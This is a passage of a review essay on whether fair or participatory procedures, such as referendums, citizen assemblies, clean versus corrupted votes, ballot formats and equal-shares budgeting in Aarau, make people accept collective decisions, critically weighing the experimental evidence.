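Her findings conflict less with the Swedish experiments than they might appear to. She found that people who think a process is fair are more willing to accept the decision, which is path B. Esaiasson and colleagues found the same in every experiment, but they doubt that governments can increase acceptance much by changing the procedure. Esaiasson was one of her dissertation advisors.

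Grimes found some encouraging evidence about what an authority can do, since residents judged the process fairer where the Rail Administration had actively informed them and engaged in dialogue. But she compared only seven communities, and their procedures weren't randomly assigned. Officials may have communicated better in places where the new route was less controversial. The panel data also can't rule out the effects of other changes between the surveys, such as a local newspaper campaign that turned readers against both the process and the agency. The Rail Administration helped pay for the research, though this doesn't show that the results are biased.

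Bianchi and colleagues found that, among job applicants, a fair procedure softens a rejection mainly for those who trust the authority. If the same is true of group decisions, a class that runs its votes honestly this year may build trust that makes the losing voters easier to satisfy next year. The Swedish experiments would not detect this benefit.

The opposite could also happen. Perceived fairness depends partly on winning (path C), so repeated defeats could wear down losers' faith in the procedure even when the votes are counted honestly. To find out which effect is stronger, researchers would have to assign fair or unfair procedures to whole classes for a year or more, then see how each class reacts to a decision that many of its members dislike.

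## Do people accept a decision more when they took part in making it?

Of the changes the Swedish researchers made to a procedure, replacing experts or politicians with a direct vote most often raised acceptance. People may accept a decision more because they took part in making it, or because they prefer to have fellow citizens decide rather than politicians. Someone who missed the vote has only the second reason. Survey experiments about referendums mostly test this second reason, since respondents read about a vote they didn't cast.

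### Referendums on questions people care about

Towfigh, Goerg and colleagues (2016), in *Do direct-democratic procedures lead to higher acceptance than political representation?*, surveyed 613 eligible voters in the German state of Rhineland-Palatinate about a week before its 2011 election. Everyone read about decisions on nuclear energy, school graduation and religious education. The researchers randomly assigned each person one decision-maker: the center-left SPD, the center-right CDU, a cross-party majority in parliament, an expert committee, or the voters themselves. People rated each decision on a five-point scale that combined five questions, including whether they accepted it, whether it made them angry and whether they would oppose it.

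On average, who made a decision had little effect on how much people accepted it. Among people who agreed with a decision equally and found it equally important, acceptance was only 0.025 points higher after a direct vote than after a decision by a party or parliament. By comparison, each step up a four-point scale of agreement with the decision raised acceptance by 0.8 points.

The average conceals a difference between important and unimportant questions. When Towfigh and colleagues let the effect vary with how important people found the issue, from 1 to 5, they got:

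effect of a direct vote = −0.306 + 0.101 × importance

A direct vote therefore lowered acceptance by about 0.2 points on issues people didn't care about, made no difference on issues they found moderately important, and raised it by about 0.2 points on issues they found very important. In a simple comparison of averages, the gain on very important issues is much larger, at 27%. It falls to about 7% after accounting for how much people agreed with the decision, presumably because those who read about a direct vote happened to like those decisions better.

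According to the abstract, the finding holds "particularly" for voters who disagree with the decision. The evidence for this is thin, because the researchers give no separate estimate for these voters. They only repeated the analysis without the answers of people who fully agreed with a decision, and the estimate for importance barely changed (0.126 per step instead of 0.124). This suggests that the pattern doesn't depend on people who fully agreed, but not that it is stronger among those who disagreed.

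The researchers also didn't assign how important the issue was to each person, so people who care a lot about an issue may simply have less faith in parties. The pattern conflicts with Earle and Siegrist's finding that procedure had no effect when the issue was important. But the procedures they studied involved stakeholder participation, which may be a poor substitute for a vote when the stakes are high.

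### Do losers accept a vote, or only call it fair?

In *Process vs. Outcome?*, Werner and Marien (2020) looked at losers separately in 12 experiments with 5,352 people in the Netherlands and Sweden. They argue that researchers often judge participation by the wrong standard when they expect it to satisfy both winners and losers. Losers nearly always find a referendum less fair than winners do, but they also find politicians' decisions less fair than winners do. The useful comparison is between the losers of a referendum and the losers of an ordinary council decision, and by that standard participation did better in all 12 experiments.

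Nine of the 12 reuse the Swedish data, however, and all measure perceived fairness, not acceptance. In the Swedish experiment on a begging ban, the referendum raised perceived fairness by 0.20 among losers, on a scale from 0 to 1, but by only 0.06 among winners, according to the appendix to *Process vs. Outcome?*. Procedural justice theory predicts this pattern. Yet the same referendum had almost no effect on acceptance across the whole sample. Unless it made winners less willing to accept the decision, which seems unlikely, losers saw the referendum as fairer but still didn't accept the decision much more. In ten of the other experiments, the effect on perceived fairness did not differ significantly between winners and losers.

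Studies of acceptance have repeatedly found that the result matters a great deal. In both survey experiments in Arnesen's *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability* (2017), people who got the decision they wanted found it much more acceptable than people who didn't.

*The legitimizing roles of respectful treatment and direct democracy in collective decision-making* (2022) reports a Czech experiment that tested real participation among 395 high school students aged 18 to 20. Chance determined whether their class voted on how to use a sum of money or experts decided for them. Voting did not make students more willing to accept the result. Feeling that their classmates had treated them with respect made them more willing, but only if they were clearly dissatisfied with the decision, and the others accepted it whether or not they felt respected.

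This supports the idea that classmates can give one another the recognition that, in the relational model, comes from authorities. But the researchers varied only who decided. They measured respect by asking students about it, so a student who had accepted the result may have remembered the discussion as more respectful than it was. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to make some discussions more respectful than others, perhaps by training the students who lead them.

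### Forty residents in the city hall

A citizens' assembly is a small group of residents, usually chosen by lot, who meet to discuss a question and recommend an answer. Political scientists call such bodies mini-publics. Most people affected by an assembly's decisions had no part in it, so if assemblies raise acceptance only among their members, they can't do much to raise it across a city.

The three Dutch experiments in Werner and Marien's collection bear on this. Respondents watched a short animated film about a dispute in their municipality. In one version of events, the municipality invited 40 randomly selected residents to the city hall, where they argued for a day, and it then did what most of them wanted. In the other version, the mayor and councilors decided. The respondents themselves were not among the 40. The effects on perceived fairness, again on a scale from 0 to 1, were:

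| Decision | Respondents | Effect of the citizen forum | Effect of the forum among losers | Effect of getting the preferred outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to open a center for 150 Syrian refugees | 796 | .09 | .09 | .13 |
| Whether to hire more police or more social workers | 760 | .24 | .24 | .04 |
| Whether to cut police or social workers | 915 | .07 | .09 | .09 |

The forum made the decision seem fairer to people who had neither attended nor got the outcome they wanted, even on a question as divisive as a refugee center. When the decision was about new police or social workers, the forum affected perceived fairness six times as much as the outcome did. In the other two cases, it raised perceived fairness by about half a point on a seven-point scale. The experiments don't show whether anyone became more willing to accept the decision.

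In these films, the municipality always followed the forum, but real governments often don't. *Scaling Up* (Germann et al., 2022) reports a survey experiment with 1,309 people in Ireland that varied whether a mini-public's recommendations took effect. Mini-publics increased perceived legitimacy among the wider public, but mostly when the authorities followed the recommendations. It made no difference whether politicians or referendum voters overturned them.

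That last finding is surprising because a referendum gives far more people a say than an assembly does, so one might expect the public to accept a referendum that overrules a few dozen citizens. Perhaps people judge an assembly by whether it achieved anything. This would fit the earlier finding that an invitation to speak can backfire when it looks insincere.

Germann et al. also found that people with low political trust accounted for the benefits of participation. Bianchi and colleagues found the opposite pattern among rejected job applicants, but in that case the distrusted manager ran the procedure. An assembly, by contrast, takes a decision partly away from the politicians people distrust. If this explains the difference, a government that wants to reach distrustful citizens gains little by consulting them politely and then deciding as before.

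### An unwanted ruling under a favored procedure

People can also have a preferred way of deciding that doesn't involve them. Zeitlin, van der Duin and colleagues (2023), in *Governance reforms and public acceptance of regulatory decisions*, surveyed 9,022 people in France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden about how the European Union authorizes pesticides. Respondents first rated packages of rules for authorizing a pesticide. The packages differed, for example, in whether national or EU authorities decide, what evidence they consider, and how closely they monitor a product once it is on the market.

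Respondents then said whether farmers should be allowed to use glyphosate, the world's most widely used weedkiller. Each saw one of the packages they had rated most highly, along with a possible ruling that went against their view. Opponents of glyphosate read that the authorities might approve it, and supporters read that the authorities might ban it. They then said whether they would accept this ruling if it came from the procedure they had been shown.

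The main analysis therefore included only people whose side had lost. There were 4,331 of them, since many respondents had no opinion on glyphosate. Those who supported the procedure had 2.1 times higher odds of accepting the ruling. Zeitlin and colleagues describe this as "more than twice as likely", but odds are not probabilities. If 30% of people accept a ruling under a procedure they don't support, odds that are 2.1 times higher correspond to about 47%, which is still a large difference. Acceptance also depended heavily on the direction of the ruling. Opponents of glyphosate who faced an approval had only about a fifth of the odds of accepting it that supporters had when they faced a ban.

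Zeitlin and colleagues take their result as strong evidence, contrary to earlier research, that better procedures can win over losers, but their design can't establish this. Everybody saw a package from the top of their own list, so only people who had supported none of the packages they rated saw a procedure they didn't support. These people may distrust the EU or dislike regulation in general, and would probably reject an unwelcome ruling however the authorities reached it. Randomly showing some respondents their favorite package and others their least favorite would have avoided the problem.

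The result also does not contradict the Swedish experiments. Like Grimes's railway surveys, it links acceptance to people's opinion of a procedure (path B), not to a change in the procedure itself.

Some of the packages may also have made the ruling less bad for its opponents. An opponent of glyphosate has more reason to tolerate an approval if the authorities will keep checking for harm and can withdraw the product. Leventhal called this correctability, and it may be one of the more practical ways to win acceptance from the losing side. But a person who accepts a decision because it is easier to reverse is responding to the outcome as well as to the procedure.

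### What people do after a vote

Economists have used games played for money to study whether people behave differently under a rule they voted for, rather than asking them whether they would accept a decision.

In the experiment that Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, describe, students played a prisoner's dilemma in groups of four. In each round, a student and a randomly chosen partner from the group each decided whether to cooperate or defect, and earned points worth two cents each:

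| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 50 | 10 |
| You defect | 60 | 40 |

Defecting earns a player more points whatever the partner does, although both players earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. After ten rounds, the group voted on whether to fine anyone who defected against a cooperating partner, which would reduce the defector's earnings from 60 points to 48. With the fine, cooperating earns more than defecting if the partner also cooperates, but it is worth the risk only for a player who is at least 94% sure that the partner will. The fine therefore works only if players trust one another to respond to it by cooperating.

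Comparing groups that chose the fine with groups that had to accept it would be misleading, because the groups that chose it may have more cooperative members to begin with, a problem economists call selection. Suppose that under a fine, 60% of the people who voted for it cooperate and 20% of those who voted against it do, regardless of where the fine came from. A group of four with three supporters will adopt the fine, and on average 50% of its members will cooperate. If an experimenter imposes the fine on groups of four with two supporters each, only 40% will. This difference could be mistaken for an effect of voting, although it comes entirely from the number of supporters in each group.

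Dal Bó and colleagues had every group vote on the fine and then let a computer decide at random whether the votes would count. If they didn't, the computer chose at random whether to impose the fine. The students learned whether there was a fine and whether the group or the computer had chosen it. Among students who had voted for the fine, the researchers could then compare those who got it from their group with those who got it from the computer. They could do the same among students who had voted against it. Any remaining difference couldn't come from what kind of people support fines.

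The fine increased cooperation 40% more when the group had chosen it than when it was imposed. For example, if an imposed fine raised cooperation by 20 percentage points, a chosen one would raise it by 28. Dal Bó and colleagues checked whether this happened because people learned from a successful vote that their partners wanted to cooperate, and concluded that it did not.

The result may not hold for every kind of task. *The Democracy Effect*, a later paper that uses a different method to remove selection, confirms the effect in the same data. But it finds no effect in an experiment where people worked for pay and nobody's earnings depended on anyone else's effort. Choosing a rule together may matter mostly when people need to rely on one another to follow it. Students who agree to keep class discussions confidential depend on one another in this way more than students whose class gives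 its money to a charity.

Cooperation in this game is also not quite the same as acceptance, because the computer collected the fine automatically and a student who hated it could not refuse to pay.

### Buying votes and excluding voters

In *Corrupted Votes and Rule Compliance*, Apffelstaedt and Freundt (2022) recruited participants online from several countries and put them in groups of 100. Half of each group would receive ten tickets for a £100 lottery and the other half none. Everyone decided whether, if they received tickets, they would give three to someone who had none. The group then voted for one of two codes of conduct, "everybody should choose Give" or "everybody should choose Don't Give", and each person decided again. Nobody faced a penalty for ignoring the code.

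In one group, the majority simply won. The researchers tampered with the vote in three others:

- They counted only the votes of people who paid 20 pence. About a third refused.
- They offered everyone 20 pence to reverse their vote, and 39% took it.
- They threw out the votes of everyone with a household income of £40,000 or less, which was half the group.

Without any code, 61% of people gave. When a code of giving won an uncorrupted vote, 85% agreed to give. Corrupting the vote lowered this by 11 percentage points, and the three kinds of tampering had about the same effect. A fifth group, on which the researchers imposed the code without an election, complied at about the same rate as the groups with corrupted votes, so corruption removed the whole benefit of voting.

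Participants made their choices for both codes before they knew which had won, so it is possible to see how those who had voted against giving would respond to losing:

| | Complied with the code of giving after a clean vote | Change after a corrupted vote (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 85% | −11 |
| Voted for giving | 96% | −11 |
| Voted against giving | 56% | −9 (not significant) |
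| Had given before the vote | 97% | −3 (not significant) |
| Had not given before the vote | 66% | −23 |

Losers complied much less than winners to begin with, but there is no sign that corruption affected them more. The estimate for losers is imprecise because only 109 people had voted against giving. Corruption most clearly reduced compliance among people who had kept their tickets the first time. Many of them followed the code after a clean vote, but corruption seems to have given them a reason or an excuse to go back to keeping their tickets.

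People objected to the procedure even though the tampering never changed which code won. Apffelstaedt and Freundt found that compliance was about 11 points lower among people whose own vote had not counted as they intended. It was also about 3 points lower for every 10 points by which people thought the tampering had shifted the count. Beliefs about how many others would comply did not explain the lower compliance. The first two findings are correlations, since people chose whether to pay or take the bribe, and those who didn't pay for a vote may already have cared less about the code.

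The opposite code, not to give, also changed behavior, but it worked equally well after a clean vote, a corrupted vote or no vote at all. People may not have needed to respect how this code was chosen, because following it meant keeping something of value. If so, a clean vote matters most for decisions that require people to give something up.

### Does corruption cost more than improvement gains?

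These studies suggest a hypothesis that would reconcile the Swedish results with the rest, which is that corrupting a procedure lowers acceptance more than improving an already decent one raises it. Most of the 27 Swedish comparisons set one decent procedure against another, so they don't test the effect of corruption. The small differences they found are what the hypothesis predicts. Refuting it would require showing that a rigged procedure also lowers acceptance only slightly.

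The Swedish experiment with biased organizers did include a rigged procedure, and its effect on acceptance was among the largest. A rigged vote is also a bigger departure from a normal one than an added discussion is, though, so the comparison needs a common measure. Perceived fairness offers a rough one. The last column below divides each procedure's effect on acceptance by its effect on perceived fairness:

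| Comparison in Sweden | Effect on perceived fairness | Effect on acceptance | Acceptance per unit of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean class vote instead of a rigged one | 0.102 | 0.135 | 1.3 |
| Referendum instead of experts (religious symbols) | 0.285 | 0.097 | 0.3 |
| Referendum instead of the council (begging ban) | 0.123 | 0.024 | 0.2 |
| Discussion before the teacher decided | 0.166 | 0.015 | 0.1 |

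The rigged vote changed perceived fairness the least of the four and acceptance the most. This supports the hypothesis, but the evidence comes from a single experiment with rigging.

The Irish results also fit the hypothesis, since a government can lose the benefit of an assembly by ignoring it. The lottery experiment fits less well. Corrupting the vote lowered compliance by 11 points, but compliance was no lower than under a code that nobody had voted on. Introducing a clean vote therefore raised compliance about as much as corrupting the vote lowered it. The hypothesis fails in this case if an imposed code counts as a decent procedure; otherwise, the experiment doesn't test the effect of improving a decent procedure.

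Unless researchers settle beforehand which procedures count as "decent", they can thus reconcile the hypothesis with any result. They could ask a separate group whether each procedure is an acceptable way to decide, and only then measure how much acceptance changes under the procedures that group approves and those it rejects. The evidence so far better supports the narrower claim that tampering can destroy whatever acceptance a vote has added. It is still unclear whether tampering can leave an organizer worse off than holding no vote.

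## Can the theory predict which voting and counting methods people will accept?

Evidence about rigged votes gives a town little guidance in choosing between honest methods, whether the choice is between marking one option and ranking several or between two ways of counting the ballots. Procedural justice theory should help, because a voting method is a procedure. But the psychologists who developed the theory had judges, police officers and managers in mind, so its concepts need some adapting before they can be used to make predictions about ballots and counts.

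### What voice, neutrality and respect predict

If people value voice, meaning the chance to state their views, they should prefer ballots that let them express more. They should find a ranking fairer than a single cross, for example, because a ranking records what they think of every option. But the inference from speaking to voting is weak, because a judge can answer a defendant's argument, while nobody responds to a ballot. If people mainly want a sign that someone has considered their views, a more expressive ballot may do little more to provide it.

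Neutrality concerns whoever runs the vote, so that person should have no discretion once the ballots are in, and voters should be able to check the count. By this standard, a simple tally is better than a method that needs a computer.

Voters can also change the result by misreporting their preferences. Suppose a first place earns two points and a second place one, and three people rank A > B > C while two rank B > A > C. A wins by 8 points to 7. If the two supporters of B move A to last place, B wins by 7 to 6. It is unclear whether neutrality covers this, because the organizer has done nothing wrong and the other three voters could have done the same.

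Rules that leave no group with nothing should make people feel more respected. According to the relational model, a minority that never gets any of the budget may conclude that it doesn't count. The minority should find a rule fairer if it gives a fifth of the voters control over about a fifth of the money. Such a rule can't be used to fill a single position, such as class president. Also, a minority that gets a share of the money gets a better outcome, which could explain any gain in acceptance even if respect plays no part.

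The three predictions can conflict. A method that combines a detailed ballot with proportional shares does well on voice and respect, but few people could check the result by hand. Procedural justice theory doesn't specify how much weight each element should get.

### One hundred voters and three winners

The theory has a more serious gap, which a small election makes visible. One hundred voters rank three options:

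| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | A | B | C |
| 35 | C | B | A |
| 25 | B | C | A |

As in the class's vote on its money, three common rules pick three different winners:

| Rule | Count | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality: the most first places wins | A 40, C 35, B 25 | A |
| Instant runoff: the option with the fewest first places drops out, and its ballots go to their next choice | B drops out, then C 60, A 40 | C |
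| Borda count: two points for a first place, one for a second | B 125, C 95, A 80 | B |

All three rules give every voter the same weight and treat all options equally. Plurality might do worse on voice because voters mark only a single cross, but the other two rules use the same ballot, so voice can't distinguish them. The choice between those two decides whether B or C wins, yet Leventhal's criteria don't distinguish them either, because an organizer can apply each rule consistently, recount the ballots on request and include everyone.

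The example does yield one prediction from neutrality. An organizer who picks the rule after collecting the rankings can elect any of the three options without changing a ballot. People should therefore be less willing to accept a result if they learn that the organizer chose the rule after seeing the votes. But this prediction doesn't favor any particular rule.

### Who counts as a loser?

Perhaps the outcome can settle what the procedure can't. In the Swedish experiments, getting the preferred outcome affected acceptance far more than the procedure did, so the rule that creates the fewest losers should be the easiest to accept. Those experiments mostly offered two options, such as a ban or no ban, which made it obvious who had lost. With three options, there are at least two ways to count:

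| Rule and winner | Voters who get their last choice | Voters who don't get their first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality, A | 60 | 60 |
| Instant runoff, C | 40 | 65 |
| Borda count, B | 0 | 75 |

If people feel they have lost only when their last choice wins, acceptance should be highest under the Borda count and lowest under plurality. If they feel they have lost whenever their first choice doesn't win, the predicted order reverses.

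Most people are probably somewhere in between. Let a first choice be worth 1 to a voter, a last choice 0, and a second choice *m*. The average value of the outcome is then:

- 0.40 if A wins
- 0.35 + 0.25*m* if C wins
- 0.25 + 0.75*m* if B wins

The prediction depends entirely on *m*, the fraction of a first choice's value that people get from their second choice. When *m* is 0.2, all three results average 0.40. Above 0.2, B has the highest average, followed by C and then A. Below 0.2, A has the highest and B the lowest.

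Procedural justice theory doesn't provide a value for *m*, which must vary with the question. A student who wants a trip to the coast may be almost as happy with a trip to the mountains. Someone who considers two of the three options immoral may see no difference between them. Before describing any voting rule, an organizer could estimate *m* by asking people how willing they would be to accept each option. Without such an estimate, a researcher could use outcome favorability to explain any order of acceptance after the fact, but not to predict the order beforehand.

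### Do people want ballots that express more?

Experiments have tested the prediction about voice more thoroughly than the others. In July 2021, researchers working with ETH Zurich's decision laboratory had 120 people, with an average age of 25, vote online on their favorite color and on four questions about COVID-19, such as lockdowns and vaccination. Everyone used four ballot formats in the same order:

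1. choosing one option
2. approving, disapproving or staying neutral on each option
3. scoring each option from 0 to 4
4. ranking the options for points

Afterward, participants rated each format from 0 to 4 on a single statement that they would comply with the result and accept it as a fair reflection of their own and others' opinions. For the colors, the median rating was 3 for every format, although scoring did slightly better in a more sensitive comparison. For COVID-19, the median was 1 for choosing one option and 3 for the other formats. People therefore seem to care more about expressing themselves when the question matters.

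On COVID-19, the median ratings were 1 for choosing one option and 3 for approval, yet the researchers' test found no significant difference. These results are hard to reconcile, because 120 people rated both methods and a gap that wide should have been easy to detect. The evidence for the advantage of scoring over a single choice is stronger.

A detailed ballot appealed most to people who knew what they wanted. Participants who put the same option first on every ballot gave a median rating of 1 to choosing one option and 4 to scoring the options. The other participants' median ratings ranged only from 2 to 3, and they didn't rate the ranking ballot significantly higher than the single choice. People without clear preferences may find it a chore to make five careful judgments.

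These ratings, however, are weak evidence about acceptance. The statement combined compliance, fairness and representation, so a low rating could reflect doubts about any of them. The researchers varied the ballot but not the counting rule, and they didn't compare participants whose options won with those whose options lost. The fixed order is also a problem, because people rated the single cross only after using three other ballots that each let them express more.

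Yang, Hausladen and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens*, asked 180 Zurich students which ballot a city should use for participatory budgeting, in which residents propose projects for part of the city's budget and then vote on them. The students voted six times on a list of 24 made-up projects, using a different format each time. The students preferred ranking five projects, or dividing ten points among five projects they had picked. They liked approving any number of projects least.

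How well a format captured students' preferences strongly predicted whether they recommended it, while how easy they found it made no detectable difference. This fits the prediction from voice, as long as voice depends on whether voters can express what matters to them and not just on how many choices they can make. The least popular format allowed the most choices. Students could approve all 24 projects but couldn't show which ones they cared about, and 105 of them gave this sort of reason for ranking it last.

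The formats also made little difference to which projects would have won, except for the format with unlimited approvals. Dividing ten points instead of ticking five boxes therefore let the students express their preferences more fully but gave them hardly any more influence. Their preference for points seems to support the idea that people value expression for its own sake, although Yang and colleagues calculated the results afterward, so the students may well have believed that their points would count for more.

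People may also miss a detailed ballot only after they have seen one. Yang and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Fairstein, Benadè and Gal with more than 1,800 people recruited online, each of whom used just one format. Those who could select up to five projects gave their ballot the highest ratings for ease of use and for capturing their preferences. People who ranked every project or divided 100 points gave lower ratings, though the points ballot also scored well.

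The contrast resembles one in the experiments by Hildreth and colleagues, between people who were refused a say and people who had never heard that they could have one. Voters who have only ever marked a cross may not feel silenced by it. If so, trying a ranked ballot and then returning to the old one could cause more resentment in a city than never trying it. The two ballot experiments used different formats and different people, so this explanation needs a direct test in which some people use one ballot and others compare several.

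### How equal shares divides a budget

Most cities with participatory budgeting fund the projects with the most votes until the money runs out. A large group that votes for the same projects can then take the entire budget. The method of equal shares is designed to prevent this. It divides the budget equally among the voters at the start, and a project can win only if its supporters can pay for it from their shares.

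A class of ten students with $100 illustrates the difference. Each student controls $10 and can support any number of projects.

| Project | Cost | Supporters | Money its supporters control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party | $70 | Students 1 to 6 | $60 |
| Board games | $50 | Students 1 to 5 | $50 |
| Plants | $40 | Students 7 to 10 | $40 |

The standard count funds the party, which has the most votes, and the remaining $30 is not enough for another project. Under equal shares, the party's supporters are $10 short. The class gets the games and the plants instead, so nine students get something they supported, compared with six under the standard count. But the most popular project loses, and student 6 gets nothing.

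When several projects are affordable, the method needs an order. It looks for the lowest price *q* at which the supporters' payments cover a project's cost:

cost = sum over supporters of min(*q* × *u*, *b*)

Here *b* is the money a supporter has left, and *u* is the value the method assigns to the project for her. In the version cities use, *u* is the project's cost multiplied by the points she gave it. A supporter who gave a project twice as many points as another supporter did pays twice as much toward it, unless she runs out of money. The project with the lowest *q* wins, its supporters pay, and the calculation starts again with what they have left. Since some money usually remains at the end, the organizers can raise everyone's starting share a little at a time and rerun the count as long as the winners still fit the budget.

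In principle, equal shares largely fits the prediction about respect, because a minority controls its own part of the budget. It does less well on neutrality, in that its results are harder to check. Any student can verify that the party got six votes, but with 33 projects and more than a thousand voters, hardly anyone could verify the winners without a computer.

### Aarau before and after the vote

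The Swiss city of Aarau used equal shares in 2023 to distribute 50,000 francs (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025, *Upgrading Democracies with Fairer Voting Methods*). Residents proposed 161 ideas, which they and the city narrowed down to 33 projects. Each of the 1,703 voters then divided ten points among at least three projects.

Hänggli Fricker, Wellings and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring legitimacy in a municipal budget decision in Switzerland*, compare the result with what the standard count would have produced from the same ballots:

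| | Standard count | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| Winning projects | 7 | 17 |
| Average cost of a winning project | 7,086 francs | 2,906 francs |
| Representation of voters | 41% | 58% |

(Pournaras and colleagues measure a voter's representation by the share of her points that went to winning projects.)

The most prominent loser was "Wild bees' paradise", the third most popular project. About 34% of voters supported it, so its supporters started with about 34% of the budget, but it would have cost 40%. The standard count would have funded it.

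Before the vote, residents looked at a simple hypothetical example and said which of the two counting methods they preferred. Afterward, they compared the projects that each method would have funded in the real vote. Pournaras and colleagues matched the answers of 252 people who had voted and taken both surveys:

| | Before the vote | After the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer equal shares | 54% | 80% |
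| Find equal shares fairer | 45% | 89% |

The change is large, but several things changed at once. People had moved from a made-up example to a real one, and equal shares had become the city's official method. Most importantly, 17 projects won instead of 7, and people may prefer the longer list of winners whatever they think of the principle of equal shares. Aarau had no comparison group, such as voters whose ballots the city counted in the standard way.

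Researchers could separate these explanations by comparing voters' views in towns like Świecie and Wieliczka in Poland. In Świecie, equal shares funded 17 of 22 projects, while the standard count would have funded 9. The numbers were closer in Wieliczka, where equal shares funded 30 of 64 projects and the standard count would have funded 23. If people favored equal shares just as strongly where the two methods funded similar numbers of projects, the number of winners would be a less likely explanation. Pournaras and colleagues surveyed voters only in Aarau.

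Explaining the method made little difference there. After voters had compared the two lists of winners, they read how each method worked, which raised the share who preferred equal shares by 5.3 percentage points and the share who found it fairer by 5.2. Pournaras and colleagues think this should reassure cities that worry about adopting complicated methods, since seeing the winners was enough to persuade people.

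The finding is harder to interpret as support for procedural justice theory, because people who call a rule fair after reading a list of what it funded may be judging the fairness of the result. The 89% would then be evidence about distributive justice, and support for the same rule might be far lower in a city where it produced a less appealing list. Voters' other answers also suggest this. Only 53% said they understood how equal shares picks the winners, and 41% thought it fair that the method makes it hard for popular projects to win, which is a consequence of protecting smaller groups.

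### Did the losers in Aarau accept the result?

Supporters of the wild bee project also preferred equal shares and found it fairer, even though their project lost because of it. Pournaras and colleagues consider this strong evidence of legitimacy. But many of these supporters probably got something else they had voted for, since each had given points to at least two other projects and more than half of all the projects won. As in the hundred-voter election, it matters whether losers miss only their favorite or get nothing.

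Some voters switched from equal shares to the standard count. They tended to support the wild bee project, to be poorly represented by the winners and to be distrustful. Those who switched the other way tended to be more altruistic and more willing to compromise. Pournaras and colleagues present these traits as causes of the switch, but their evidence is a statistical model that predicts some survey answers from others, so a voter might also have become distrustful because her project lost.

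On a scale from 0 to 10, the 343 people who answered the survey rated their acceptance of the outcome at 8.4 on average and their satisfaction with it at 6.4, so people can accept a result they don't much like. These ratings don't show that equal shares made them more accepting. In the municipality of Ehrendingen, Hänggli Fricker and colleagues asked 245 residents about the 2020 budget, which had passed in an ordinary majority vote, and average acceptance was 9.2. Most of these residents had supported the budget, so comparing the two acceptance averages is weak evidence about which method is better.

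The few people in Ehrendingen who opposed the budget are more informative. On an 11-point scale, their median acceptance was 5, compared with 11 for supporters, and they rated the vote as much less fair. Opponents who considered the vote fair were more accepting than those who didn't, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and the researchers conclude that a fair process can't necessarily make up for losing. The comparison was between groups of 8 and 16 people, so the result is compatible with anything from no benefit to a large one.

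Hänggli Fricker and colleagues also argue that a new method makes people think about fairness separately from the outcome, but the wording of their questions alone could explain the difference they found. In Ehrendingen, people's ratings of their influence, the fairness of the vote and their acceptance all rose and fell together, while in Aarau the fairness ratings formed a separate group. Residents of Ehrendingen rated how fair the vote was and how fairly it had treated them. Residents of Aarau instead gave opinions about the result, saying whether the budget should have gone to fewer, more expensive projects and whether the winners were too similar.

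Five of Aarau's districts got more projects under equal shares than they would have under the standard count, and none got fewer. The prediction about respect concerns whether people in those districts felt more like full members of the city, which nobody seems to have measured. Feelings might also have changed after the survey, since only 9 of the 17 projects were complete by the end of 2024, well over a year later.

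### Two counts side by side

The Zurich experiment compared the counting methods under more controlled conditions. After voting, the students saw two sets of winning projects, labeled A and B. One came from the standard count and the other from equal shares, but both used simulated ballots, so no student's vote had affected either. They rated both on five-point scales:

| | Standard count | Equal shares |
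|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the outcome | 2.83 | 3.44 |
| Fairness | 2.99 | 3.61 |
| Trustworthiness of the method | 3.07 | 3.44 |

The students gave these ratings before anyone told them how the methods worked, so they were judging the results, as people in Aarau had. The display highlighted each project's district and category, which made an uneven distribution easy to spot.

Some students then read a description of both methods. Only 49% said they understood equal shares well, compared with 87% for the standard count, but they still considered equal shares fairer and more trustworthy. This counts against the prediction that people will favor a count they can check for themselves. The result may be different where people suspect the organizers. Students in a university laboratory have little reason to think that anyone would falsify a count, so they have less need to check it.

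Under the standard count, students thought the outcome fairer if it included more of the projects they had chosen, but under equal shares there was no significant relationship. Winning also had a weaker link to satisfaction under equal shares, with a coefficient of 0.88 compared with 1.95 under the standard count. If this held in real votes, equal shares would reduce the gap between winners and losers, which few of the changes to procedures in earlier experiments did. But the students had lost only an imaginary project, and they rated their satisfaction, not whether they would go along with the decision.

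Finally, the students chose which method should pick the winning projects, knowing that the choice would affect their pay. The odds of choosing equal shares were about 2.5 times higher for each point by which a student was more satisfied with it than with the standard count, and about 1.7 times higher for each extra point of perceived fairness. Satisfaction with the result predicted the choice better than fairness did, which isn't surprising when people earn more if their own projects win. Perhaps more notably, fairness still predicted the choice.

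None of these studies compares counting rules while holding the outcome constant. Hänggli Fricker and colleagues came close with an experiment in which ninety students in Fribourg read about a municipality that chose a project by decree, by majority vote, by Borda count or by quadratic voting, where each additional vote for the same option costs more than the last. The researchers independently varied whether the student's preferred project won. This design could show whether losers accept a Borda count more readily than a majority vote, but the 2024 article examines how different ratings of legitimacy relate to one another and doesn't report how the rules compared.

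### Majority or unanimity?

Small groups often choose between deciding by majority and requiring everyone to agree. Procedural justice theory seems to favor unanimity, because each member has a veto and the others have to listen to her objections if they want a decision. But unanimity also favors whatever happens if the group can't agree, so it doesn't treat the options equally. Among the hundred voters, none of the three options could win unanimously unless many people gave way.

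Psychologists have studied the question since at least the 1970s. In *The behavioral support of four group decision processes*, Castore and Murnighan (1976) examined how members' support for a decision related to their own preferences and to the agreement within the group. Later laboratory work suggests that members of groups that must be unanimous tend to feel more committed to the decision, though the decision itself may be worse.

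Members of groups that need unanimity may be more committed simply because they get a better deal. In negotiation experiments, these groups were more likely than majority-rule groups to find agreements that served all their members' interests. Majority-rule groups that followed a fixed agenda divided resources more unequally and more often formed coalitions against the remaining member.

*Effects of two procedural factors on group decision-making*, a study of mock juries, largely avoids this problem. Whether the juries decided by majority or unanimity made no significant difference to their verdicts, but it did affect how members responded afterward. This suggests that people can react to a decision rule even when it doesn't change the result. It doesn't establish that every group will be happier with unanimity, especially if one holdout prolongs the deliberation for hours.

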